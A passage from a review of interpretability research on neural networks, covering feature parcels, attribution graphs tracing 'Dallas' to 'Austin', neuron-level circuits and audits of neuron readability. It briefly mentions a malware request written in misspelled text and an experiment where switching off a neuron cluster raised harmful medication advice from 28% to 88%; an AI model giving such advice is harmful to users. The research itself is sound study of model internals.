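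*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) then tested what such groups do by cutting all the weights into and out of a group and measuring the loss of accuracy. A group counted as important if removing it reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of neurons did, and as coherent if it reduced accuracy more unevenly across image categories than removing a random set did. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, concludes that clustering finds important and coherent groups, but that some groups are neither. Researchers therefore have to test each cluster before treating it as a module.

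### Parcels of features

Two studies from 2026 ran such tests on language models. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, grouped the features of sparse autoencoders into "parcels", a term from brain mapping. They gave Gemma 2 2B and two larger models a wide range of benchmark questions and recorded how strongly each feature fired on each sentence of the answers. They discarded features that fired rarely or on almost everything, then grouped those with similar responses. A parcel can contain features from several layers, though the method slightly favours nearby ones.

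Sun and colleagues tried between 10 and 300 parcels for Gemma 2 2B and chose 270. They based the choice partly on how well separated the clusters were, and partly on a language model's judgement of whether the parcels' descriptions were specific, accurate and distinct. The parcels are therefore readable partly by design. The researchers acknowledge this, and say they used the judgements only to set the number of parcels, not to validate the map.

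They offer other evidence that the parcels are not arbitrary. When they repeated the clustering with 16 different settings, the overlap between matching parcels averaged 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The descriptions also helped predict which parcels would be active on new datasets, but only weakly. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.21 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for the best alternative methods.

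To find out what the parcels do, Sun and colleagues linked them to 45 capabilities, such as verification and causal reasoning. They then suppressed a parcel and measured how much less probable the correct answer became. The table shows the average fall in the probability of each token in the answer, calculated from log probabilities.

| Model | Parcel most strongly linked to the capability | Unrelated parcel |
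|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 16% |

These differences were statistically significant. In a reverse test, the researchers compared the effects of suppressing related and unrelated capabilities, each represented by a weighted set of parcels. Three of the six differences in these two models were not significant.

Two details of the method make the results harder to interpret. The links came partly from earlier interventions of the same kind, so the test is partly circular. Also, "suppression" subtracts each feature's largest observed activation, even where the feature is inactive, rather than just switching the feature off. This may put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, which is one reason the comparison with unrelated parcels is more informative than the size of the fall.

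Adjusting the parcels can also change what a model writes. Sun and colleagues strengthened up to three parcels and weakened up to three others, which raised the share of harmful requests that Gemma 2 2B refused on one benchmark from 38.3% to 98.6%. The same procedure raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 72.4% to 79.8%. The procedure also improved Llama's scores on three tests of factual accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points.

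All these interventions change a parcel's features at once, so they cannot show whether only the parcel's total activity matters. The same problem arises with the two features that feed one neuron.

Sun and colleagues also arranged the capabilities in four levels: perception, representation, abstraction and application. They assigned the levels themselves, guided by Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning goals by difficulty. The descriptions of parcels linked to a level generally matched that level's description better than they matched the other levels' descriptions. But similarity between descriptions made up half of the score that linked parcels to capabilities, so some agreement was inevitable.

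To test the order of the levels, they separately trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. The models answered two-step questions better if their training had also included one-step questions. This is evidence that simple skills help a model learn complex ones, but it does not show that parcels at one level of Gemma combine into parcels at the next.

### Neurons for language, logic, objects and people

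In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied the MLP neurons of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They did not use a dictionary, so their results do not depend on its size. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, each of which neuroscientists have linked to a different network in the human brain.

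Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer:

contribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation affects the model's preference for the correct answer. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two versions and the answer depends on that activation.

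The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). For each pair of tasks, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list had 1,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain would share about 230 and two in different domains about 60. Even related tasks mostly have different top neurons, so a domain is not a fixed block of neurons. Still, when an algorithm grouped the tasks by overlap alone, it largely recovered the four domains.

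To test the neurons' effects, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and changed their values during another. They set each neuron to the value it would have had on the alternative version of the second task's problem. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the neurons | Other tasks in that domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
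| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The others were, and the overall pattern appeared in all six models.

The first row is hard to interpret because the problems 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 have the same grammar, so neurons that handle grammar should have almost the same values on both. Replacing one value with the other would barely change these neurons, and the model could still add correctly even if addition depended on them. A further experiment on one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, reduces this worry. Han and colleagues set the language neurons to zero, which lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points elsewhere. The separation remained, although the effect on language was less than half as large.

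Another possible explanation is that tasks in the same domain have similar prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. To test this, Han and colleagues measured prompt similarity in four ways. None of the measures recovered the domains as well as neuron overlap did, and belonging to the same domain still predicted more overlap after they accounted for similarity. But this remaining effect was much smaller with the measure that best captured the meaning of whole sentences than with the other three.

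They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can do most of the language tasks but fails at the reasoning tasks. It had separate neurons for language but no clear division between kinds of reasoning, so the method is unlikely to find four modules in every model. This result is weaker evidence against the influence of shared templates, because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, which left little for the method to detect.

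The boundaries between domains are clearest among the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues took the top 5% for each task instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% between tasks in the same domain and 10.2% between tasks in different domains. In Qwen2.5-32B, interfering with these larger sets lowered performance by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and 16.6 points on tasks in other domains. The model therefore uses many neurons that several domains share along with the specialised ones, and treating the four domains as self-contained would leave out much of the computation.

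### Separate effects or a common rule

Damage to a module can impair one kind of behaviour even if the module never influences any other module. The closest thing to a rule of interaction in either study is Sun and colleagues' map of connections between parcels. Each feature f writes a direction d_f into the residual stream, and each feature g has an encoder that reads a direction e_g. The connection from parcel p to parcel q is

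S(p → q) = average of cos(d_f, e_g)

over all pairs in which f belongs to p, g belongs to q, and g is in a later layer.

This average can hide what the individual features do. Suppose parcel p has two features, and parcel q has one, which receives the weighted sum of their activities.

| Connections from the two features | Average | Input to q when they are at (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
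| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 and −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The map would show the same connection in both rows, but the total activity of p determines its effect on q only in the first. In the second, the same total can excite or inhibit q.

A strong connection between two features may not indicate a computation. For example, dog features in adjacent layers may match almost perfectly only because both detect the same vector in the residual stream. The formula also leaves out what the attention and MLP layers do in between.

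Sun and colleagues supplement the map with correlations between parcels across the tokens of an answer. They note that these correlations do not establish directed influence, and use the map to help interpret them. Some of the values look like artifacts. On a test of social bias, the coupling between two parcels differed by 8.68 between fair and biased answers, on a scale that stretches correlations close to 1. A gap this large means the correlations were almost perfect in at least one group of answers. Very short answers would produce this automatically, since any two points lie on a straight line.

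A parcel's relation to behaviour can also reverse between datasets. A parcel for identifying countries was more active in false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but more active in true answers on NQ-Open, a set of plain factual questions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model needs to check the facts it recalls on TruthfulQA, whereas on NQ-Open it mainly needs to recall facts and put them together. This is plausible, and it is compatible with a stable rule if the rule includes the parcels that do the checking. Nobody has tested such a rule by changing one parcel and measuring the others. Sun and colleagues list directed interactions and systematic perturbations as topics for future work.

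Han and colleagues also leave open whether the modules interact. Of the four kinds of neurons, only language neurons appear in early layers, and the researchers suggest that they parse the problem before the reasoning neurons work on it. If so, setting the language neurons to zero should damage reasoning, but this lowered scores on the other domains by only 0.7 points. One possible reason is that the researchers scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt. Neurons that parse earlier words could pass information to the reasoning neurons without being identified.

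## Tracing "Dallas" to "Austin" through features and groups of features

Researchers have also measured how one group of features affects another on single prompts. The best-known example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer from similar sentences, or it could have first identified the state as Texas, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

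### Replacing the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activations into features but doesn't explain how the layer computes those activations. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons. This makes it easier to calculate how one feature affects a later one.

Anthropic used a cross-layer version, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

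a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) lists the strengths of the features there, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns 0. Training penalises prediction errors and, as with sparse autoencoders, large numbers of active features. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

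A feature that writes to many layers can replace a chain of near-duplicates. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks for the country that goes with Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a path with seven steps of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it may leave out part of the process. In the layer-by-layer version, features for Copenhagen and Denmark also strengthened one another in turn, which the cross-layer graph does not show. The number of units and steps therefore depends partly on the kind of transcoder.

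### From features to supernodes

The attention layers remain in place, and how strongly they connect two tokens depends on the whole prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore record the attention pattern on one prompt and hold it fixed, as they do with the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream. They also add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt as constants called error nodes. The stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt only because these constants correct for the errors.

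With all this fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, which the researchers draw as an attribution graph. The edge from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t, summed over the layers ℓ from s up to the one before t

Here a_s is the strength of feature s, d_s(ℓ) is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that feature t reads. J(ℓ) is the linear map from the output of s at layer ℓ to the input of t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention layers.

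Suppose that a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and that a "say a capital" feature has strength 1 and a weight of 1. Each edge is the strength times the weight, so the edges are 3 and 1, and "say Austin" receives a total input of 4, three-quarters of it from "Texas". If "say Austin" has a threshold of 3.5, removing "say a capital" lowers the input to 3 and switches "say Austin" off. An edge measures how much a feature contributed on this prompt, so researchers still have to intervene to find out what would happen without that feature.

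Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the edges' signs and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If "Texas" supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies half of the input to the output "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.3. Pruning the less influential nodes and edges typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

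A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of features, many of which do similar things on the prompt. The researchers group related features by hand into supernodes, which become the boxes in a simplified diagram. To calculate the edge between two supernodes, they first add up the inputs each feature in the later supernode receives from the earlier supernode. They then average these totals, giving more weight to features that get more of their input from outside their own supernode.

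### Suppressing and swapping groups

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" promote a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both promote "say Austin". Both also raise the probability of "Austin" directly, as do the Dallas features, so the graph contains a direct route from Dallas to "Austin" as well as the two-step route through Texas.

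The graph describes the stand-in model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They chose the groups before measuring the effects. To suppress a group, they set its features to negative multiples of their original strengths, because setting features to zero often changes the output too little. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on the Texas group. Suppressing "say a capital" stopped Haiku from naming a capital.

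On a similar prompt about Oakland, a group of California features occupied the same place as the Texas features in the first graph. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, Haiku output "Sacramento".

The swap is better evidence for a coarse unit than suppression alone, which mainly shows that a group matters. It tests a rule, "give the capital of this state", on a state that the prompt did not supply. The rule correctly predicted the new answer even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. In other swaps, the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly when those features did not represent a US state, as one would expect if the later computation is adapted to US states.

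The effects on other features are weaker evidence than Haiku's answers. During an intervention, the researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must agree with the graph. The method does not force Haiku to say "Sacramento", but Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect, so the size of an effect may be exaggerated.

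The swap does not test closure, because it changes all the features in a group at once. One of the Texas features responds to law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues think its legal side matters little on this prompt but could be important on others. If so, the Texas features may be interchangeable for a question about capitals but not for one about state law.

### How much of the model the graph captures

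Ameisen and colleagues tested the stand-in for an 18-layer research model without using error nodes or frozen attention. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases because it used prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

The researchers also compared the graphs with the results of switching features off in the original model. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. When they disturbed both the stand-in and the original, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers. The graphs are more trustworthy for short steps than for long chains, so the final answer is an important check on the Dallas graph.

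Error nodes can hide the part of a computation that matters most. They send input to features but receive none, so we cannot trace a path back past one. In one example, a user asks for malware in misspelled text with erratic capitalization, and Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the misspelled words are error nodes, so the graph includes features for refusal but does not show what activated them.

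Freezing attention hides other steps. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku can supply "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph also does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct option.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, which they call a biased sample. The Dallas case is therefore good evidence that groups of features can play distinct roles in a language model, but little evidence of how often they do.

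### From one prompt to many

Each edge depends on how strongly the source feature is active and on the attention pattern, both for a single prompt, so the same two features can have a different edge, or none, on another prompt. The graph also leaves out inactive features, even if the answer depended on another feature suppressing them.

The members of a group can change too. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have even narrower features. A "say during" supernode would therefore need different members on different prompts. The group might be a more stable unit than any of its features, but only if the changing members affect later features in the same way.

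To look for rules that hold across prompts, the researchers calculated the part of each connection that does not depend on the prompt:

V(s→t) = Σ d_s(ℓ) · e_t, summed over the layers ℓ between the features

They call this a virtual weight. Because millions of features share one residual stream, many pairs have large weights by accident. In the 18-layer model, even among the largest one in a million positive weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Such connections probably play no role in the model's behaviour. The researchers therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the features are active together:

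E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is the average over the text. This removed many meaningless connections, but it also made the results depend on the choice of text. It handles inhibition poorly as well, because a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely be active alongside it.

The clearest general pattern came from addition. When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, some features estimate the size of the sum while others work out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Suppressing the features for the final 6 left the estimate mostly intact but changed the answer from 95 to 98. The virtual weights contain the same structure for other sums. For example, features for answers that end in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. Addition was unusually easy to study because the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

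Lindsey and colleagues also found that when Haiku refuses requests, its features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. Here the network itself combines several specific features into a single general one, whereas the Texas supernode exists only because researchers grouped its features.

### Who decides the groups

Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model to complete an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. The differences between the three might matter on a prompt about digital cameras. In general, the researchers want the features in a group to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction. But they choose the grouping to suit the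 claim they are making, which they acknowledge is somewhat subjective.

Lindsey and colleagues tried clustering features by their directions or edges, but neither method produced all the groups they needed. Grouping by hand is slow. They report that it usually takes one to two hours per graph to understand the overall picture, plus time for testing. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relied on human experts to work out the final circuit.

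*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) is an early attempt to automate the work. A language model writes additional prompts related to the original question, and features go into the same supernode if their responses to these prompts indicate the same role and label. This typically gives 30 to 50 supernodes per circuit. To test a supernode, the method compares the effect of changing it with the effect of changing a random set of features from outside all the supernodes, with the same number in each layer. If changing the supernode has a larger effect, the number of features changed can't be the only reason.

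Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then sorted the descriptions into groups. This cost between about 5 and 60 cents per graph. In a test on 15 graphs that people had already annotated, a language model had to pick out a group's member from ten features. The model succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81–83% for automated groups of similar size, compared with 22% for random groups. However, the automated groups had an advantage because they were based on the same descriptions that the test used. When the test used the original text examples instead, the model succeeded about 82% of the time for both human and automated groups.

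Patel and colleagues then applied the method to Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Suppressing this group generally made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening it made the answer more likely. GPT-5 mini was given the question and Gemma's likely answers, which presumably indicated which state to look for, but it could only form a Texas group if the graph contained features that looked like Texas. The result is therefore evidence that Gemma often represents the intermediate step.

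The method worked much less well on addition, where the steps are less obvious from the text that activates a feature. Across about 200 problems, only 12 of 1,885 groups had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to a digit in the question or a general tendency to output numbers. On a sample of the graphs for these problems, the groups still scored 87% on the test of picking out a member, so a group can be easy to recognise without explaining the computation. The method also does not use the edges between features, so it cannot show whether the features in a group affect later layers in the same way.

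### The same route through neurons

The supernodes would be more convincing if they did not depend on transcoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They used each neuron's activity, whereas earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, which mixes the neurons' contributions. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's contribution more accurately, by treating the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers on each prompt.

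Their main test was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They kept the neurons in a proposed circuit C and set the others to their average activity. If m measures the preference for the correct verb, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

where "none" means that every neuron has its average activity. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full preference. The researchers also averaged out the circuit and kept everything else, in which case a score near 0 means that they had missed little. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. The sentences followed four simple templates, so the result may not extend to less regular tasks.

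Arora and colleagues then asked the chat version of the model about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: Dallas, Texas, "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match Anthropic's categories, even though the researchers used a different model and different units. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the most likely answer, and suppressing the Texas group produced the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state.

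The names fit some of the neurons only loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes or detects words that end in "un". These neurons may play the named role on this prompt, but the names do not describe what they do in general.

The same team later automated the grouping of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, gave each neuron two profiles, one for how much each word in the prompt contributes to its activity and one for how much it contributes to each likely answer. If two neurons' input profiles have a similarity of p and their output profiles have a similarity of q, their overall similarity on that prompt is

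2pq / (p + q)

with negative values of p and q replaced by 0. Values of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, while neurons with opposite effects on the answers get 0 however similar their inputs are. The method averages this score over the prompts on which both neurons appear, then clusters the neurons. It therefore groups neurons by what they do across several prompts, although the researchers still choose the number of clusters.

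With 64 clusters, switching off most of them had little effect on the Dallas answer. The table gives three exceptions.

| Cluster switched off | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin, 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin, 52.7% (Oklahoma, 22.1%) |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin, 98.4% |

These effects fit the labels, but the clusters differ from the groups made by hand. One cluster is labeled "Dallas Texas", whereas Lindsey and colleagues treated Dallas and Texas as separate steps. The clusters were also poorly separated. Their silhouette score, which compares a neuron's similarity to its own cluster with its similarity to the nearest other cluster, was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Other ways of dividing the neurons might therefore fit almost as well.

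Labels were less reliable in a second experiment, in which Llama sometimes told a hurried user to take five leftover pills at once. It normally gave harmful advice in 28% of responses. Switching off a cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label suggests. But switching off one labelled "medication safety deflection" reduced it to 0%, the opposite of what its label suggests.

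### Why different parts can give the same story

Anthropic's features and Arora and colleagues' neurons may agree because Haiku and Llama perform the same coarse computation with different parts, just as different chips can run the command c = a + b. The interventions support this explanation, since both models named other states' capitals after researchers suppressed part of the route from Dallas through Texas. Choosing neurons with suitable descriptions would not guarantee that result.

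Prior knowledge also contributed to the agreement. Anyone who knows that Dallas is in Texas can guess the intermediate step, and Arora and colleagues had Anthropic's categories to compare with. They selected 9% of the neurons in their circuit, partly because the descriptions were meaningful. The other 91% might be redundant, or they might do something that the coarse account leaves out.

The results were more mixed when Patel and colleagues compared features and neurons within a single model, Gemma. On the same 100 questions, their method grouped 60% of the features but only 22% of the neurons. On a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. Information about Vermont might be spread more widely across the neurons, or the neurons' descriptions might be too vague for GPT-5 mini to recognise it. In either case, a method that depends on descriptions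 can give different coarse accounts of the same network.

The agreement is good evidence that both models can reach "Austin" through an intermediate state. It is weaker evidence that the six groups are natural units, because any two-step answer to this question needs something to represent Texas. A better test would use a task whose intermediate steps nobody can guess. One team could group a model's features while another independently groups the same model's neurons. They could then suppress a group of neurons and check whether the corresponding group of features weakens while the others stay the same.

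## Neurons as the units of language models

Arora and colleagues traced a route from "Dallas" to "Austin" through a model's own neurons, without a dictionary. If most neurons are readable, researchers don't have to pick a dictionary size before studying how units combine, because training has already fixed the units. In the October 2026 essay that describes his retrained image classifiers, Cammarata argued that most neurons are readable. Two sets of experiments on language models followed in November, along with the first detailed criticisms.

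### Two signs for each neuron

The neurons in many current language models, including the Qwen and Llama families, are slightly more complicated than ReLU neurons. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input x, passes the first through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. The first sum therefore acts as a gate. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector.

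| Gate, g·x | Second sum, u·x | Activation, a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

When the gate is open, the neuron can be strongly active in either direction, adding a positive multiple of w in one case and of −w in the other. The two cases can have different causes and effects, so Cammarata judges them separately and calls each a pole of the neuron.

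### An audit of Qwen3-32B

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though these poles often respond to a few related things too. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand 2–4%. Estimates from 2023 were far lower. Bricken and colleagues rated the interpretability of neurons in their one-layer transformer on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These studies used different models, tools and standards, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the neurons themselves.

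The 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be for the examiner to count it. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but it also responds more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, though his samples are relatively small. He treats any single score as a rough guide and cares more about why different things activate the same neuron.

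Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations turned out to predict that the next word was "boat". The team's tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Better tools can reveal real connections, but a person who studies a puzzling neuron for long enough may also find one that the network doesn't use. One control would be to mix the activating texts of two randomly chosen neurons and count how often examiners still find a single function for the mixture.

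### Neurons that grow offshoots

Superposition and Cammarata's account make different predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, a network can put unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely interfere, so we can infer little about the rest from any one of them. Cammarata instead proposes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one thing, extends to related things, and then extends to things related to those. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

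A visual example in 高's account of the essay starts with a neuron for rapeseed flowers. The neuron extends in one direction to other yellow things and in another to round ones, and also to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli. The example also shows a weakness of the idea, because a person can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps, so a plausible path is not strong evidence that the neuron followed it.

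The order of growth is easier to check. If the account is right, copies of the model saved during training should show the neuron responding to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself". Cammarata has watched neurons grow during training and reports that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. They grew to respond to concepts reasonably close to those they already responded to.

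The word "recursive" suggests self-similarity, but the examples only show that one loose description, "extends to something related", fits every step. The steps themselves differ, since "iy" and "diy" share letters while "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning. A measurable version would need numbers that stay the same from one level to the next. Suppose that every response has three offshoots and that each offshoot is half as strong as its parent. There would be one response of strength 1, three of strength ½, nine of strength ¼, and so on. The number of responses above strength s would then grow roughly as

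N(s) ∝ s^(−log 3 / log 2), or about s^(−1.58)

A researcher could look for a power law by counting a neuron's distinct responses at different thresholds. A chain of two steps is too short to distinguish a power law from any other kind of growth. Even a perfect power law would describe only what excites a single neuron, while the self-similarity that matters for larger units concerns how they affect one another.

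### How many neurons a prediction needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues (2026) tested the case for neurons more systematically. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each MLP layer into groups called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and one shared expert is always on.

In every layer and for every token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Although this removed 92.2% of those neurons' activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss was 2, it would rise by 0.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. This is evidence against the idea that most of the computation lies in faint patterns across thousands of neurons. However, because the loss is an average,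 it would rise by the same amount if 1% of tokens became over 300 times less probable and the others did not change.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that these figures come from a single model. The study measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons on every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs is about 20 times as high.

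| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the way the study sets its limit. A larger model usually has a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller amount and the limit is stricter. Still, even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect descriptions, nobody could follow that many on every token without combining them into larger units.

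In the same study, inneratom-ai also questions how sparse the Goodfire model is. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched, and counting its neurons raises the share kept under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked the neurons of all the active experts together, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the limit.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly similar tokens, each of that expert's neurons will have its strongest activations on only a few kinds of token. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. This may not be true of the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert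 depends much less on the token's identity.

These objections are about how many neurons a model needs and don't address whether people can interpret them. inneratom-ai planned a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure and asked Goodfire for criticism, but the post had no comments a day after it appeared.

### Sorting a neuron's activity by its circuits

The texts that activate a neuron can look unrelated even though the neuron does the same thing in all of them. Tigges and colleagues therefore describe neurons mainly by their place in a computation. For a neuron's strong activations, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They call the resulting small circuit around the neuron a subcircuit, and they cluster similar subcircuits into modes. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

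Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the others, and the rest had only a few modes that mattered. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so they claim that a neuron's important activity has a short description, which may list more than one role.

The researchers use random directions in the layer as baselines, because finding few modes for a neuron would mean little if the clustering method found just as few for any direction. A random direction mixes many neurons, so we would not expect it to have a few consistent roles. If neurons are special units, their modes should be fewer and easier to describe than those of random directions.

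To test the descriptions, the researchers had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and summarise its behaviour. Another model then used the summary to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This task is fairly easy for many neurons. For example, random text seldom mentions Colorado, so a passage that should make a Colorado neuron fire is easy to pick out. A harder test would use passages about neighbouring states.

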